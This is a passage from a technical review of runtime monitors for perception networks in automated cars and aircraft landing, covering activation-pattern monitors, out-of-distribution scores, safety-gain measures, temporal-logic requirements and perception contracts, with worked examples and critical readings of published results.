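Engineers build and use the monitor in four steps:

1. After training, they run all the training images through the network again and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each class c, they store the patterns of these images in a set Z_c.
3. They enlarge Z_c by adding every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ neurons. The number of differing neurons is called the Hamming distance.
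4. On the road, when the network assigns an image to class c, the monitor looks up the image's pattern in the enlarged set. If the pattern is missing, it raises an alarm.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the only stored pattern for "car" is 001. With γ = 1, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. If the network labels a scooter as a car and the pattern is 110, the monitor raises an alarm.

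Real layers are larger, and a layer of forty neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible patterns. With γ = 2, the monitor must also accept up to 820 neighbours of each stored pattern. It therefore stores the set of accepted patterns as a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one neuron at a time and merges branches that lead to the same results. To allow one differing neuron, the software removes each neuron's test separately from the original diagram, so that either value is accepted, and combines the resulting diagrams. A lookup takes at most one step per monitored neuron. The diagrams become impractical above roughly 200 neurons, so in larger layers the engineers monitor only the neurons with the greatest influence on the class.

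Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits and, for the stop sign only, on German traffic signs:

| Images | γ | Images that raised an alarm | Alarms on misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
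| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

A larger γ produces fewer alarms, each more likely to mark a real error, but the monitor misses more errors. The network misclassified 1.19% of the digits. The monitor caught 69% of these errors at γ = 0 (7.66% × 10.70% / 1.19%) and 16% at γ = 2. The stop-sign percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images. In a set of that size, γ = 3 would give 11 alarms, 6 of them on real errors, so the 54.54% figure rests on very few cases.

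An alarm proves that the pattern lies outside the stored set. Cheng and colleagues regard this certainty as an advantage for certification over detectors that offer only probabilities. However, an alarm does not prove that the network made a mistake. Even at γ = 2, about two thirds of the alarms were for digits that the network had classified correctly. The monitor also needs a class to choose which set to search, so it can raise an alarm when a detector labels a scooter "car", but not when the detector misses the scooter entirely.

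### Scoring how unusual an image is

Many monitors try to detect out-of-distribution inputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use a simple monitor of this kind for aircraft landing. They measure four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which describes how varied the pixel values are. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities with a lower and an upper limit, to each property and cut off the extreme values, for example at the 1% quantile. The monitor raises an alarm when an image falls outside the remaining range on any property.

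The rule can be written as one score. Let m_j(x) be the value of property j in image x, and F_j(m) the share of the fitted distribution that lies below m. Then

s(x) = max over j of |2·F_j(m_j(x)) − 1|.

A property value in the middle of its distribution contributes 0, and an extreme value contributes almost 1. To cut off 1% at each end, the monitor raises an alarm when s(x) > 0.98.

Suppose the car in the pedestrian example enters an unlit road, and only 0.4% of the training distribution is darker than the current image. Brightness then contributes |2 × 0.004 − 1| = 0.992, and the monitor raises an alarm even if the pedestrian's reflective jacket makes detection easy. On a street at dusk, 30% of the distribution is darker, so brightness contributes 0.4. If the other properties are also normal, the monitor raises no alarm, and the detector could still miss someone in a dark coat.

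The four separate ranges also ignore combinations. An image can have a common brightness and a common amount of edges even if the two never occurred together in training. The rule will also raise false alarms on up to 8% of images that are just like the training images, because it cuts off 2% of the values for each of the four properties.

### Unusual, wrong and dangerous

Hodge and colleagues illustrate the limits of detecting unusual images with a traffic-sign detector in a European car. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training set contains too few examples. The network may also have failed to learn a third sign that appears often enough in the training set. A perfect detector of unusual images could flag the Chinese sign and the rare sign, but it would not flag the third, because that sign is not unusual.

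In the landing study, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected many images that the runway detector handled correctly and missed many that it got wrong. Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness changes to their test images, each at three levels of severity. In medium fog, the detector was wrong on 26.1% of the images, while the monitor rejected 78.6%. The detector had handled three quarters of the rejected images correctly. With medium frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of the images, but the monitor rejected only 19.4% and missed 85% of the errors. The fog evidently changed the four properties more than the blur did, although the blur caused more detector errors.

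Many studies count a monitor as successful when it flags the altered images. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that this score doesn't depend on the monitored network, so a monitor would score the same with a perfect detector as with a useless one.

A wrong output is not always dangerous either, as with the missed pedestrian on the far pavement. A monitor's value therefore depends on what the car would have done with the output and what the car does after the alarm.

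### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that take this into account. They compare the detector f with the same detector guarded by a monitor m, and with an ideal detector f* that is always right. For each situation x, the safety return R^S adds up the safety scores over the rest of the drive, with a low score for a collision. The mission return R^M does the same for progress towards the destination. With E for the average over all situations in the ODD, weighted by how often they occur, the measures are

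safety gain: SG = E[ R^S(f with m) − R^S(f) ]

residual hazard: RH = E[ R^S(f*) − R^S(f with m) ]

availability cost: AC = E[ R^M(f) − R^M(f with m) ].

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the progress lost to alarms. Nobody can calculate the averages exactly, so engineers estimate them on a labelled test set with simplified returns. The simplest choice treats every wrong output that the monitor accepts as equally harmful and every correct output that it rejects as equally costly. For n images, the measures become

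SG = (wrong outputs rejected) / n

RH = (wrong outputs accepted) / n

AC = (correct outputs rejected) / n.

Suppose a detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 60 of these and 90 that the detector got right. Then SG is 0.06, RH is 0.04 and AC is 0.09. With any monitor, SG and RH add up to the detector's error rate, here 0.10. The ratio SG / (SG + RH), here 60%, is the detection coverage, provided the errors are hazardous and the alarms come in time.

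The way safety and availability are measured can change the verdict on a monitor. In the CARLA simulator, Guerin and colleagues tested a car with a YOLOv5 detector and an emergency brake as a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations with image disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and whether detected objects appeared too suddenly, and each alarm stopped the car. Measured image by image, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Measured by accidents and driving time, the safety gain and residual hazard were both 0.075 and the availability cost was 0.800, which means the monitor prevented half of the accidents but the car lost 80% of its driving time.

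The difference arises because each drive had 220 images and a single false alarm ended it. A false-alarm rate that seems low per image therefore becomes very high per drive. The harsh fallback also added to the lost time, since a car that only slowed down after an alarm would have lost less. Ferreira and colleagues note that most studies of monitors don't investigate the response to an alarm.

### Three monitors in an aircraft landing study

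The landing study by Dario and colleagues applies these measures to a combination of monitors. A network finds the runway in camera images so that the system can work out the aircraft's position. Each test image contains exactly one runway, and the ODD consists mainly of a geometric cone along the approach path, so the task is much simpler than perceiving a city street. The study is useful here because it tests three kinds of monitor on the same images.

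The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and orientation with the limits of the cone, such as a distance to the runway of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. The out-of-distribution monitor checks the four image properties described above. The third monitor, for out-of-model-scope inputs, checks for signs that the network is failing, even on ordinary images. The model scope is the set of inputs on which this network is correct. Here the monitor groups the activations recorded for correct detections and encloses each group in a box defined by minimum and maximum values. It rejects a detection whose activations lie outside every box.

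Dario and colleagues trained a small YOLOv5 network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, meaning that it missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. The last column of the table gives the safety gain of a hypothetical monitor that rejects the same share of images at random.

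| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
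| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors. They also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the network had handled them correctly, which is more than three good images for every bad one. Dario and colleagues say the availability they reached is too low for safety-critical use.

They also see evidence that the monitors complement each other, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The random column weakens this argument, since three monitors that rejected images at random would rarely pick the same ones, and their gains would also nearly add up. On ordinary images, the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors were barely better than chance at finding errors. The out-of-model-scope monitor found almost twice as many as chance would.

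This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, because the test set includes images from outside the approach cone, which the monitor should reject even when the network is right. The out-of-distribution monitor was also useful on the artificially damaged images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images and the monitor rejected all of them. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6% of these errors, probably because the noise distorts the activations it relies on. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out damaged images first and using the activations to judge the rest.

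### A readable monitor that caught no hazards

For cars, Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, present a monitor whose rules a human can read. It learns from records of when a detector missed something, together with the weather, the type of street, the time of day and measurements such as brightness and contrast. From these it forms groups of similar conditions, each represented by a typical example p_k. Current conditions o belong to group k to the degree

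μ_k(o) = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p_k‖² / σ_k²),

which is 1 at the typical example and falls towards 0 with distance, and σ_k sets how quickly it falls. Membership is therefore gradual, which is why the method is called fuzzy. Each group has a rule of the form "if the conditions resemble this example, expect the detector to be reliable".

Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images from BDD100K, a collection of real driving scenes, with a large YOLOv5 model as the detector. The monitor formed ten groups and marked two as unreliable: dark city streets on clear nights, and certain city streets on overcast days. They excluded these conditions from the operational design domain (ODD), then compared the monitor with other monitors within the remaining ODD. They first counted any missed object as an error, then only missed cars in the region directly ahead, which they treated as hazardous.

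| Monitor | SG, any miss | RH, any miss | AC, any miss | SG, hazardous | RH, hazardous | AC, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0.0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

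For hazardous misses, the fuzzy monitor has by far the lowest availability cost, 0.032, but its safety gain is exactly zero. By these measures, it made the car slightly less available and no safer, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would have done better. The results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than other monitors do.

The image counts here are calculated from the published decimals. The fuzzy monitor raised 84 alarms. The detector had missed something in 46 of those images, but none of them contained any of the 13 hazardous misses. The decision tree caught 3 of the 13, naive Bayes 5 and the neural network 11, but the neural network did so by rejecting more than three quarters of all images. The fuzzy monitor's result of zero is uncertain with so few hazardous cases, because a monitor that catches one hazard in ten on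 average would miss all 13 about a quarter of the time.

The sum of SG and RH should also be the same in every row, because the detector is the same, but it differs. The rows for the fuzzy monitor and the decision tree are consistent with the full validation set of 2,626 images, while those for naive Bayes and the neural network are consistent with a subset of 2,291. Small differences between these two pairs therefore mean little.

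Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the restricted ODD, which leaves little hazard for a monitor to remove. That is a fair reason for a small gain, but other monitors found hazardous misses under the same definition. The readable rules seem more useful before release, when engineers can use them to decide which conditions to exclude from the ODD.

### Monitors for missed objects

For the pedestrian detector, a missed person is the most dangerous error. Yet only one of the 16 methods compared by Schotschneider and colleagues is designed to detect missed objects. Most of the others aim to detect out-of-distribution inputs or deliberate attacks, and many have been tested only on image classification, where every image has a label, so no object can be missed. Ferreira and colleagues add that published results conflict, and that several methods performed poorly when some of the same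 researchers retested them.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) addresses missed objects directly. It monitors CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on nuScenes, a set of recordings of real city drives. The monitor summarises the activations of whole layers, so it doesn't need a detected object to start from. For each channel of a layer, it calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum and two percentiles. A small network, trained on recordings in which the misses are known, processes these summaries from four successive lidar frames spanning 1.5 seconds.

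A frame counted as an error if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 were errors. The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error-free frame, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Monitor | AUROC |
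|---|---|
| Low detector confidence | 0.436 |
| Distance to the 50 nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 |
| Trained monitor, four frames | 0.704 |

The detector's confidence did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because crowded scenes contain more objects to miss and also more objects that the detector recognises with high confidence. The distance score measures how far the current activations are from familiar ones, so it is an out-of-distribution method in the wider sense. Training on known misses gave better results than the distance score, and using several frames helped a little more.

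The best monitor still isn't close to practical use on its own. To catch 95% of the frames with an error, it has to raise an alarm on 75.9% of the frames without one. In the test set, this produces about 870 justified alarms and 3,870 false ones, so 82% of the alarms are false, compared with 85% if the monitor sounded constantly. If it only has to catch half of the errors, it raises an alarm on 23.9% of the error-free frames. Some of the missed objects may have been harmless, such as a parked car at the edge of the corridor, but the labels don't separate these from the dangerous ones.

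Predicting the accident instead of the perception error avoids that problem. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors several modules of the driving system Apollo in CARLA and estimates from their combined behaviour whether a collision is coming. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor improved the share of dangerous frames it caught by up to 37.8 percentage points, with a median warning time of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds, which is long enough to brake from city speeds. But at ten frames a second, a 5% rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average, unless the car waits for several alarms in a row, which shortens the warning time.

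## Using one specification for tests and monitors

Most monitors of perception networks learn from recorded data what a normal image or activation looks like. Engineers can also build a monitor from a written requirement, as they did before neural networks. They can then use that requirement as a test oracle on simulated drives before release and as a check on the live object list afterwards, so failures in tests and on the road are violations of the same requirement.

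### From a sentence to a formula

In 2018 an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. As Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) recount in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, several sensors had detected her, but the perception system did not settle on one class for her, so it could not predict her path. A requirement against this kind of error has to cover more than one image. The paper's requirement is that a new object must receive a class within one second and keep it until it disappears.

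Temporal logics express such requirements as formulas, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Signal temporal logic, which engineers commonly use for control systems, describes a fixed set of signals, such as speed and distance. An object list has no fixed length, so in 2018 researchers introduced timed quality temporal logic. Its formulas can range over all objects in an image, refer to their class and confidence, and store the time of an image for later comparison. Hekmatnejad and colleagues extended it to spatio-temporal perception logic, which adds regions, so formulas can also refer to the overlap, area or distance of bounding boxes.

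Take this requirement for the pedestrian detector: a pedestrian detected with a confidence above 0.8, away from the image border, must stay in the object list for the next half second unless another object hides them. In slightly simplified notation:

□ ∀a@x. [ C(a) = pedestrian ∧ P(a) > 0.8 ∧ inner(a) → □ ( τ − x ≤ 0.5 → (∃b. b = a) ∨ hidden(a) ) ]

hidden(a) = ∃c. c ≠ a ∧ σ(c) ∩ σ(a) ≠ ∅

The box □ means "in this image and all later ones". The quantifier ∀a@x covers each object a in the current image and stores the time of that image as x. The symbol τ is the time of the image being examined. C is the class, P is the confidence, and inner(a) is true if the object is away from the border. σ(a) is the pedestrian's bounding box at time x, and σ(c) is the current box of another object. The pedestrian counts as hidden if the two boxes overlap.

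Here is an invented trace at ten images a second. The boxes have the same height, so only their horizontal extent in pixels matters.

| Time | Pedestrian 7, confidence | Pedestrian 7, box | Van 3, box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0.86 | 300–340 | 420–600 |
| 0.1 s | 0.84 | 304–344 | 415–595 |
| 0.2 s | not in the list | none | 410–590 |
| 0.3 s | not in the list | none | 405–585 |
| 0.4 s | 0.72 | 316–356 | 400–580 |
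| 0.5 s | 0.83 | 320–360 | 395–575 |

At 0.0 seconds the pedestrian meets all three conditions, so the formula requires them in the next five images. At 0.2 seconds they are missing, and the van's box doesn't overlap the pedestrian's last box, so the trace violates the requirement whatever later images show. If the van's box had begun at pixel 330, the pedestrian would have counted as hidden and the trace would have passed.

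The overlap rule is permissive, because a box can overlap the pedestrian's in the image even when its object is behind them, and on a crowded pavement almost every box overlaps another. The formula also relies on the tracker to give the same person the same number in every image. If the tracker renumbers pedestrian 7 as pedestrian 9, the monitor falsely reports a disappearance.

### Running the formula in the car

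Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) present *PerceMon*, a tool that turns such formulas into online monitors. Each monitor stores only as many past images as its formula needs and, if the formula refers to the future, waits for the later images. For the pedestrian formula, a monitor that waits for the full half second reports a result at 0.5 seconds, 0.3 seconds after the pedestrian vanished. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in that time. Engineers can avoid the delay by rewriting the formula to refer to the past instead of the future, so that it requires anyone who was in the list with high confidence during the last half second to be there now or be hidden.

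The rewriting must preserve the meaning, and similar-looking formulas can mean different things. One of PerceMon's example formulas requires every object with a confidence above 0.8, away from the margins, to have been in the previous image with a confidence above 0.7. The trace above satisfies this from the second image onwards, because the pedestrian reappears with a confidence of 0.72, which then rises to 0.83. But a trace violates the formula if a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector recognises them at once with a confidence of 0.85, even though the detector worked correctly.

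A monitor can evaluate short formulas quickly enough for use at runtime. In CARLA, with the YOLO detector and a tracker, PerceMon needed 7 microseconds per image for this formula with two objects in view and 0.54 milliseconds with ten. The time grows exponentially with the number of object variables in the formula, so a requirement that relates four or five objects takes far longer to check. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only speed, not how many detector errors the formulas caught.

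The lack of ground truth on the road is a bigger obstacle. In simulation, a formula can range over the simulator's list of objects, but in the car it can range only over the objects the detector reports. A detector that never reports anyone therefore satisfies "every detected pedestrian stays in the list". The tests and the monitor can share consistency requirements, but only the tests can check the most important requirement, that the detector finds the pedestrian at all.

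Consistency checks are still worth having because they can find errors without ground truth. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied a similar rule, that a confidently detected object may vanish only if something occludes it, to the human labels that serve as ground truth in KITTI, a widely used set of recorded drives. In 17 of 21 sequences, they found that annotators had been inconsistent about which objects they marked as largely occluded.

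All these formulas require a list of named objects. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) removes this requirement by applying temporal operators to a network's internal representation of the image, for example to its similarity to a reference image. The experiments concern robots that handle objects, so how well this works in traffic is unknown.

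### Perception contracts

The thresholds in the pedestrian formula, 0.8 and half a second, are plausible guesses. A perception contract ties such thresholds to what the rest of the car needs. It specifies what perception may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee to the planner and controller.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give a mathematical definition. Let x be the true state, such as the distance to the car ahead, and e the environment, such as fog. Perception h turns them into an output y = h(x, e), the controller g turns y into a command, and f gives the next state. R is a set of safe states that the car never leaves if perception is perfect. A contract M assigns to every true state a set of permitted outputs, and it must meet two conditions:

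conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for all x in R and all environments e in the contract

correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for all x in R and all y in M(x).

Correctness means that the permitted errors are harmless. Engineers can prove this without looking inside the network, because it depends only on the controller and the physics. Conformance means that the network stays within the permitted errors. This depends on the network and the weather, so engineers have to establish it with data. Tests therefore look for a state and an environment in which the network's output falls outside M(x).

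### Contracts that add up to "no crash"

Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2024), in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, carried this through for a simulated motorway. They work at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, and tested InterFuser, a publicly available neural driving agent. They count a situation as dangerous if a car ahead in the same lane is closer than the braking distance plus one metre, where the braking distance at speed v is v²/(2 × 4.6). Their contracts form a chain:

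1. Perception estimates the position of every other car to within 2 metres, in the right lane, and never places a car that is ahead behind.
2. Control brakes whenever the estimated situation is dangerous.
3. From 1 and 2 it follows that the car brakes whenever the true situation is dangerous.
4. The environment obeys certain rules; for example, a car that brakes at a safe distance stays at a safe distance.
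5. From 3 and 4 it follows that the car never runs into another one.

A model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a model, verified the two implications within seconds. Goyal and colleagues used the same model to generate tests. They described each traffic situation by the positions of two other cars, at two moments, on a three-by-three grid around the tested car. They then had the model checker try to prove that the situation could never occur, and used the counterexample as the test scenario. They ran 144 such scenarios in CARLA, each in two kinds of weather, and monitored every contract on the 288 recorded drives.

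| Contract | Drives with a violation | Violations in the dangerous period before a crash |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | 62 | 62 |
| Driving agent (3) | 151 | 57 |
| Perception (1) | 169 | 58 |
| Control (2) | 127 | 52 |

The monitors also show which component failed, but in 51 of the 62 crashes they did not single one out, because both perception and control violated their contracts. Goyal and colleagues then split control into a planner, which estimates how far the car can safely go, and a braking decision. In 45 crashes the decision contract was violated, meaning that the car did not brake even though the planner's estimate indicated danger.

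The contracts are treated as drafts. If the proof fails, the component contracts are too weak and need tightening. If a simulated drive violates a contract but the behaviour was acceptable, the contract is too strong and needs to be loosened or have a constant adjusted. If the car crashes while every component satisfies its contract, the model or its translation to the simulator must contain a mistake.

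One of these repairs weakens the result. The model checker found that the car could pass from "safe and not dangerous" to "unsafe" within a single one-second step, so Goyal and colleagues added an environment contract that rules this out. In simulation, 146 of the 288 drives violated that contract because other cars cut in too closely. The proof of "no crash" therefore depends on an assumption that failed in half the tests. Goyal and colleagues point out that no drive violated an environment contract in the dangerous period before a crash, but this contract could not have been violated then, because it applies only while there is no danger.

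The perception monitor in this study also compares estimates with the simulator's true positions, so it could not run in a real car. It would also often raise an alarm when no crash followed, because at least 107 of the 169 drives that broke the perception contract ended without one.

### Deriving the contract from the controller

Goyal and colleagues wrote their contracts by hand. Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues instead start from the controller, model everything in the system except the network, and compute the weakest assumption about the network's outputs under which the system stays safe. The weakest assumption is the one met by every network with which the system is safe, and by no others.

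Such an assumption can be weaker than the usual accuracy target, as an invented example shows. A car approaches a parked van at 10 m/s and takes ten images a second, so it moves one metre per image. It needs 6.25 metres to stop under full braking at 8 m/s². Once perception reports an obstacle at 12 metres or less, the controller brakes fully and keeps braking. Working backwards from the collision shows that the image at 7 metres is the last one that can prevent it. The weakest assumption is therefore that perception reports 12 metres or less at least once by then, so the network can miss the van in five of the six images from 12 to 7 metres. Many networks with which this car never crashes would fail a target such as "an error below one metre in every image". But if the controller released the brake whenever perception stopped reporting the van, the assumption would have to be much stricter.

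In this form, the assumption is a test requirement, because it refers to the true distance. A monitor needs a version that refers only to reported distances. This version is stricter because it has to allow for every true distance that could have produced a given report. Goyal and colleagues object that bottom-up methods of this kind scale poorly to systems with several networks and neglect moving traffic.

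Miao and colleagues deal with the missing ground truth by reading the contract backwards. Given an output y, they ask which true states could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }.

If perception estimates that the car ahead is 30 metres away in fog, the set of possible true distances may run from 22 to 33 metres. The controller then acts as if the distance were 22 metres, the riskiest value in the set. If the network conforms to the contract, the true distance is always in the set and the automated car provably stays safe. The car drives more carefully when perception is less certain, so it needs no separate alarm.

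The tests in CARLA covered cruise control with lane keeping on three tracks, with three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them chosen to be extreme. All 54 combinations were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe when the two networks detected cars and lanes. The correction made 33 of these safe, and drives took 2.8% longer on average. In the other 12, the true state had fallen outside the set.

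Nobody can calculate the set exactly for a real network, so Miao and colleagues estimated it with another network, trained on 5,000 pairs of true states and outputs. The estimated set contained the true state in 91.2% of new cases. If misses were independent, ten consecutive sets would all contain the true state only 40% of the time. The proof is sound, but its condition, that the set contains the true state, fails regularly. The safety of a given drive then depends on whether a miss happens at a dangerous moment.

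### Metamorphic relations as monitors

Metamorphic relations, which serve as test oracles for unlabelled images, need no ground truth and can move into the car almost unchanged. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) built *MARMOT* on this idea for networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. For every image the monitor makes an altered copy, runs the network on both and measures how far the outputs depart from the relation. If the copy is a mirror image, the steering should change sign, and the score is

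u = | −steering(image) − steering(mirrored image) |.

If the network steers 0.20 to the right on the original and 0.05 to the left on the copy, the score is 0.15. The monitor smooths the score over ten images and raises an alarm if the result is more than 10% above the highest value from a set of normal laps. The monitor needs one extra run of the network per image.

Ayerdi and colleagues tried five relations, based on mirroring the image, darkening it, adding noise, blurring it and altering its contrast. They used a simulated car and a small rover that follows coloured tape at up to 0.4 m/s. Some drives had external disturbances, such as fog, noise or filters on the image. In others, the network itself was faulty, for instance because they had trained it on wrong labels. The table gives the share of track departures that each monitor warned of. A slash separates the results for the rover's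 two circuits.

| Monitor | Rover, filtered images | Rover, faulty network | Simulator, weather and light | Simulator, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored image | 35% / 65% | 100% / 100% | 54% | 43% |
| Altered contrast | 6% / 4% | 77% / 77% | 17% | 88% |
| Variational autoencoder | 9% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Ten networks compared | 31% / 37% | 53% / 33% | 26% | 22% |

The relations did best on faulty networks. But Ayerdi and colleagues scored all monitors on recordings, so running the same check before release would have exposed those networks. A car needs a monitor mainly for external disturbances, and the results for those are mixed. In the simulator, the autoencoder gave warning of every departure. On the rover, all the methods did much worse with external disturbances when they had to warn one or two seconds ahead.

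On the first circuit, the mirror relation also raised needless alarms in half of the laps in which a filter disturbed the image but the rover stayed on the track. No single relation was best everywhere, so engineers would have to choose one by testing on their own car. For a pedestrian detector, the mirror relation would apply to the boxes. It would then raise an alarm for a person whom the network finds only in the mirrored image, whereas the consistency formulas cannot raise one for someone who was never in the list.

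### One mistake in both measures

If a shared specification contains an error or leaves something out, the tests and the monitor will be wrong in the same way. For example, the pedestrian formula begins with "C(a) = pedestrian". If the detector labels a wheelchair user as a bicycle and then loses them, the formula doesn't apply, so the test passes and the monitor in the car raises no alarm.

A less obvious case is in the Trento study, where InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 metres and Goyal and colleagues adapted the definition of "a car ahead" to that range. By their own braking formula, a car at 60 km/h needs 30 metres to stop. If the end of a traffic jam is 25 metres away, the car can no longer avoid it, but under the contracts there is no car ahead and therefore no danger. They thus judge the perception module by a standard that includes its own range limit. This also affects their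 finding that the car could still have braked in time in only one of the 62 crashes, because they checked for that possibility only after the danger, as the contracts define it, had begun.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared specification can raise the chance that tests and monitor both miss a hazard. Suppose a specification has a 5% chance of omitting a given hazard, and the tests and the monitor each independently miss 10% of the hazards it includes. With a shared specification, both miss the hazard with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² ≈ 6%. With two independent specifications, the probability is (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1)² ≈ 2%. The advantage of separate specifications shrinks if both teams work from the same standard and accident reports, because they will then tend to omit the same hazards. Two specifications can also contradict each other, so that a detector passes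 every test and then triggers constant alarms from the monitor.

Ordinary drives usually reveal when a specification is too strict, because they violate it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues first required that an object's confidence never fall by more than 10% within two seconds. They found this too strict, since one image with unusually high confidence is enough to cause a violation, and limited the requirement to newly detected objects. A specification that is too lax doesn't produce these violations, so the mistake can go unnoticed.

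A proof can reveal that some specifications are too lax. As printed, the perception contract of Goyal and colleagues limits how far the estimated position may fall short of the true one, but not how far it may exceed it. A perception module that placed every car 50 metres too far ahead would satisfy it. This is probably a misprint, because the proof needs both limits. Tests and monitors built on the printed formula would accept the module, but the model checker would not. A proof cannot reveal similar mistakes in the top-level requirement or the model of the environment.

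Tests can also use an oracle that does not come from the specification. In three of the 62 crashes, the car and all its components satisfied their contracts. Goyal and colleagues detected these crashes only because the simulated car had a collision sensor. Another car had struck the simulated car while changing lanes and dragged it along, which their definition of a crash did not cover. Zheng and colleagues propose routinely using counterexamples from tests to correct the contracts, and keeping the contracts under version control together with the network, its training data and the operational design domain (ODD).

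A third remedy is to monitor the specification's own assumptions. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) derive a safety proof, test code and monitors from a single formal model of two cars keeping their distance. The monitors check whether the model allows each observed step. If the car ahead brakes harder than the model's maximum, the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. This works for vehicle control, where the model has few variables. In a real car, however, the position of the car ahead comes from perception, so the monitor would accept a wrong position as long as it changed plausibly.

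The objection is therefore stronger for omissions than for errors. Tests and monitors can reasonably share a specification if at least one test oracle and one monitor don't depend on it. The oracle could be a collision sensor in simulation, and the monitor could be a lidar check in the car that reacts to any solid object in the lane, whatever its class. The wheelchair user might then trigger an alarm even though nobody had written a rule for them.

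## Turning test failures into monitors, and alarms into tests

A shared specification catches only the failures that somebody thought to describe. Failures found in simulation can also serve as training examples for a monitor, and alarms on the road can become new test scenarios. Neither use needs a written rule for correct perception, but the tests still need a requirement on the whole drive, such as "no collision", to separate failed runs from safe ones.

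### Learning a monitor from safe and unsafe runs

Torfah and Seshia (2022), in *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, present a method for monitoring systems with a black-box component, which engineers can run but not inspect. Here the ODD is the set of conditions the component can handle without endangering the system. Engineers have to discover these conditions by experiment, since they are not written down in advance. The monitor reads a sequence of measurements and predicts whether the system is about to leave the ODD.

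The method is a loop:

1. A simulator runs many scenarios sampled from an environment model, such as a Scenic program.
2. The requirement on the drive labels each moment as safe or unsafe, depending on what happens a set time later.
3. Engineers remove every signal that a real car could not measure. The simulator knows how dense the fog is, but the car has only the contrast of its camera image.
4. A learning algorithm fits a monitor, for example a decision tree, to the remaining signals and the labels.
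5. Conformance testing runs new scenarios and compares the monitor's predictions with what then happens. Each missed violation or false alarm is a counterexample.
6. The counterexamples join the training data, and the algorithm fits a new monitor.

Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates the definition behind this loop. Let σ be a sequence of observations, φ the requirement and d the number of steps the monitor should look ahead. Then σ belongs to the ODD if

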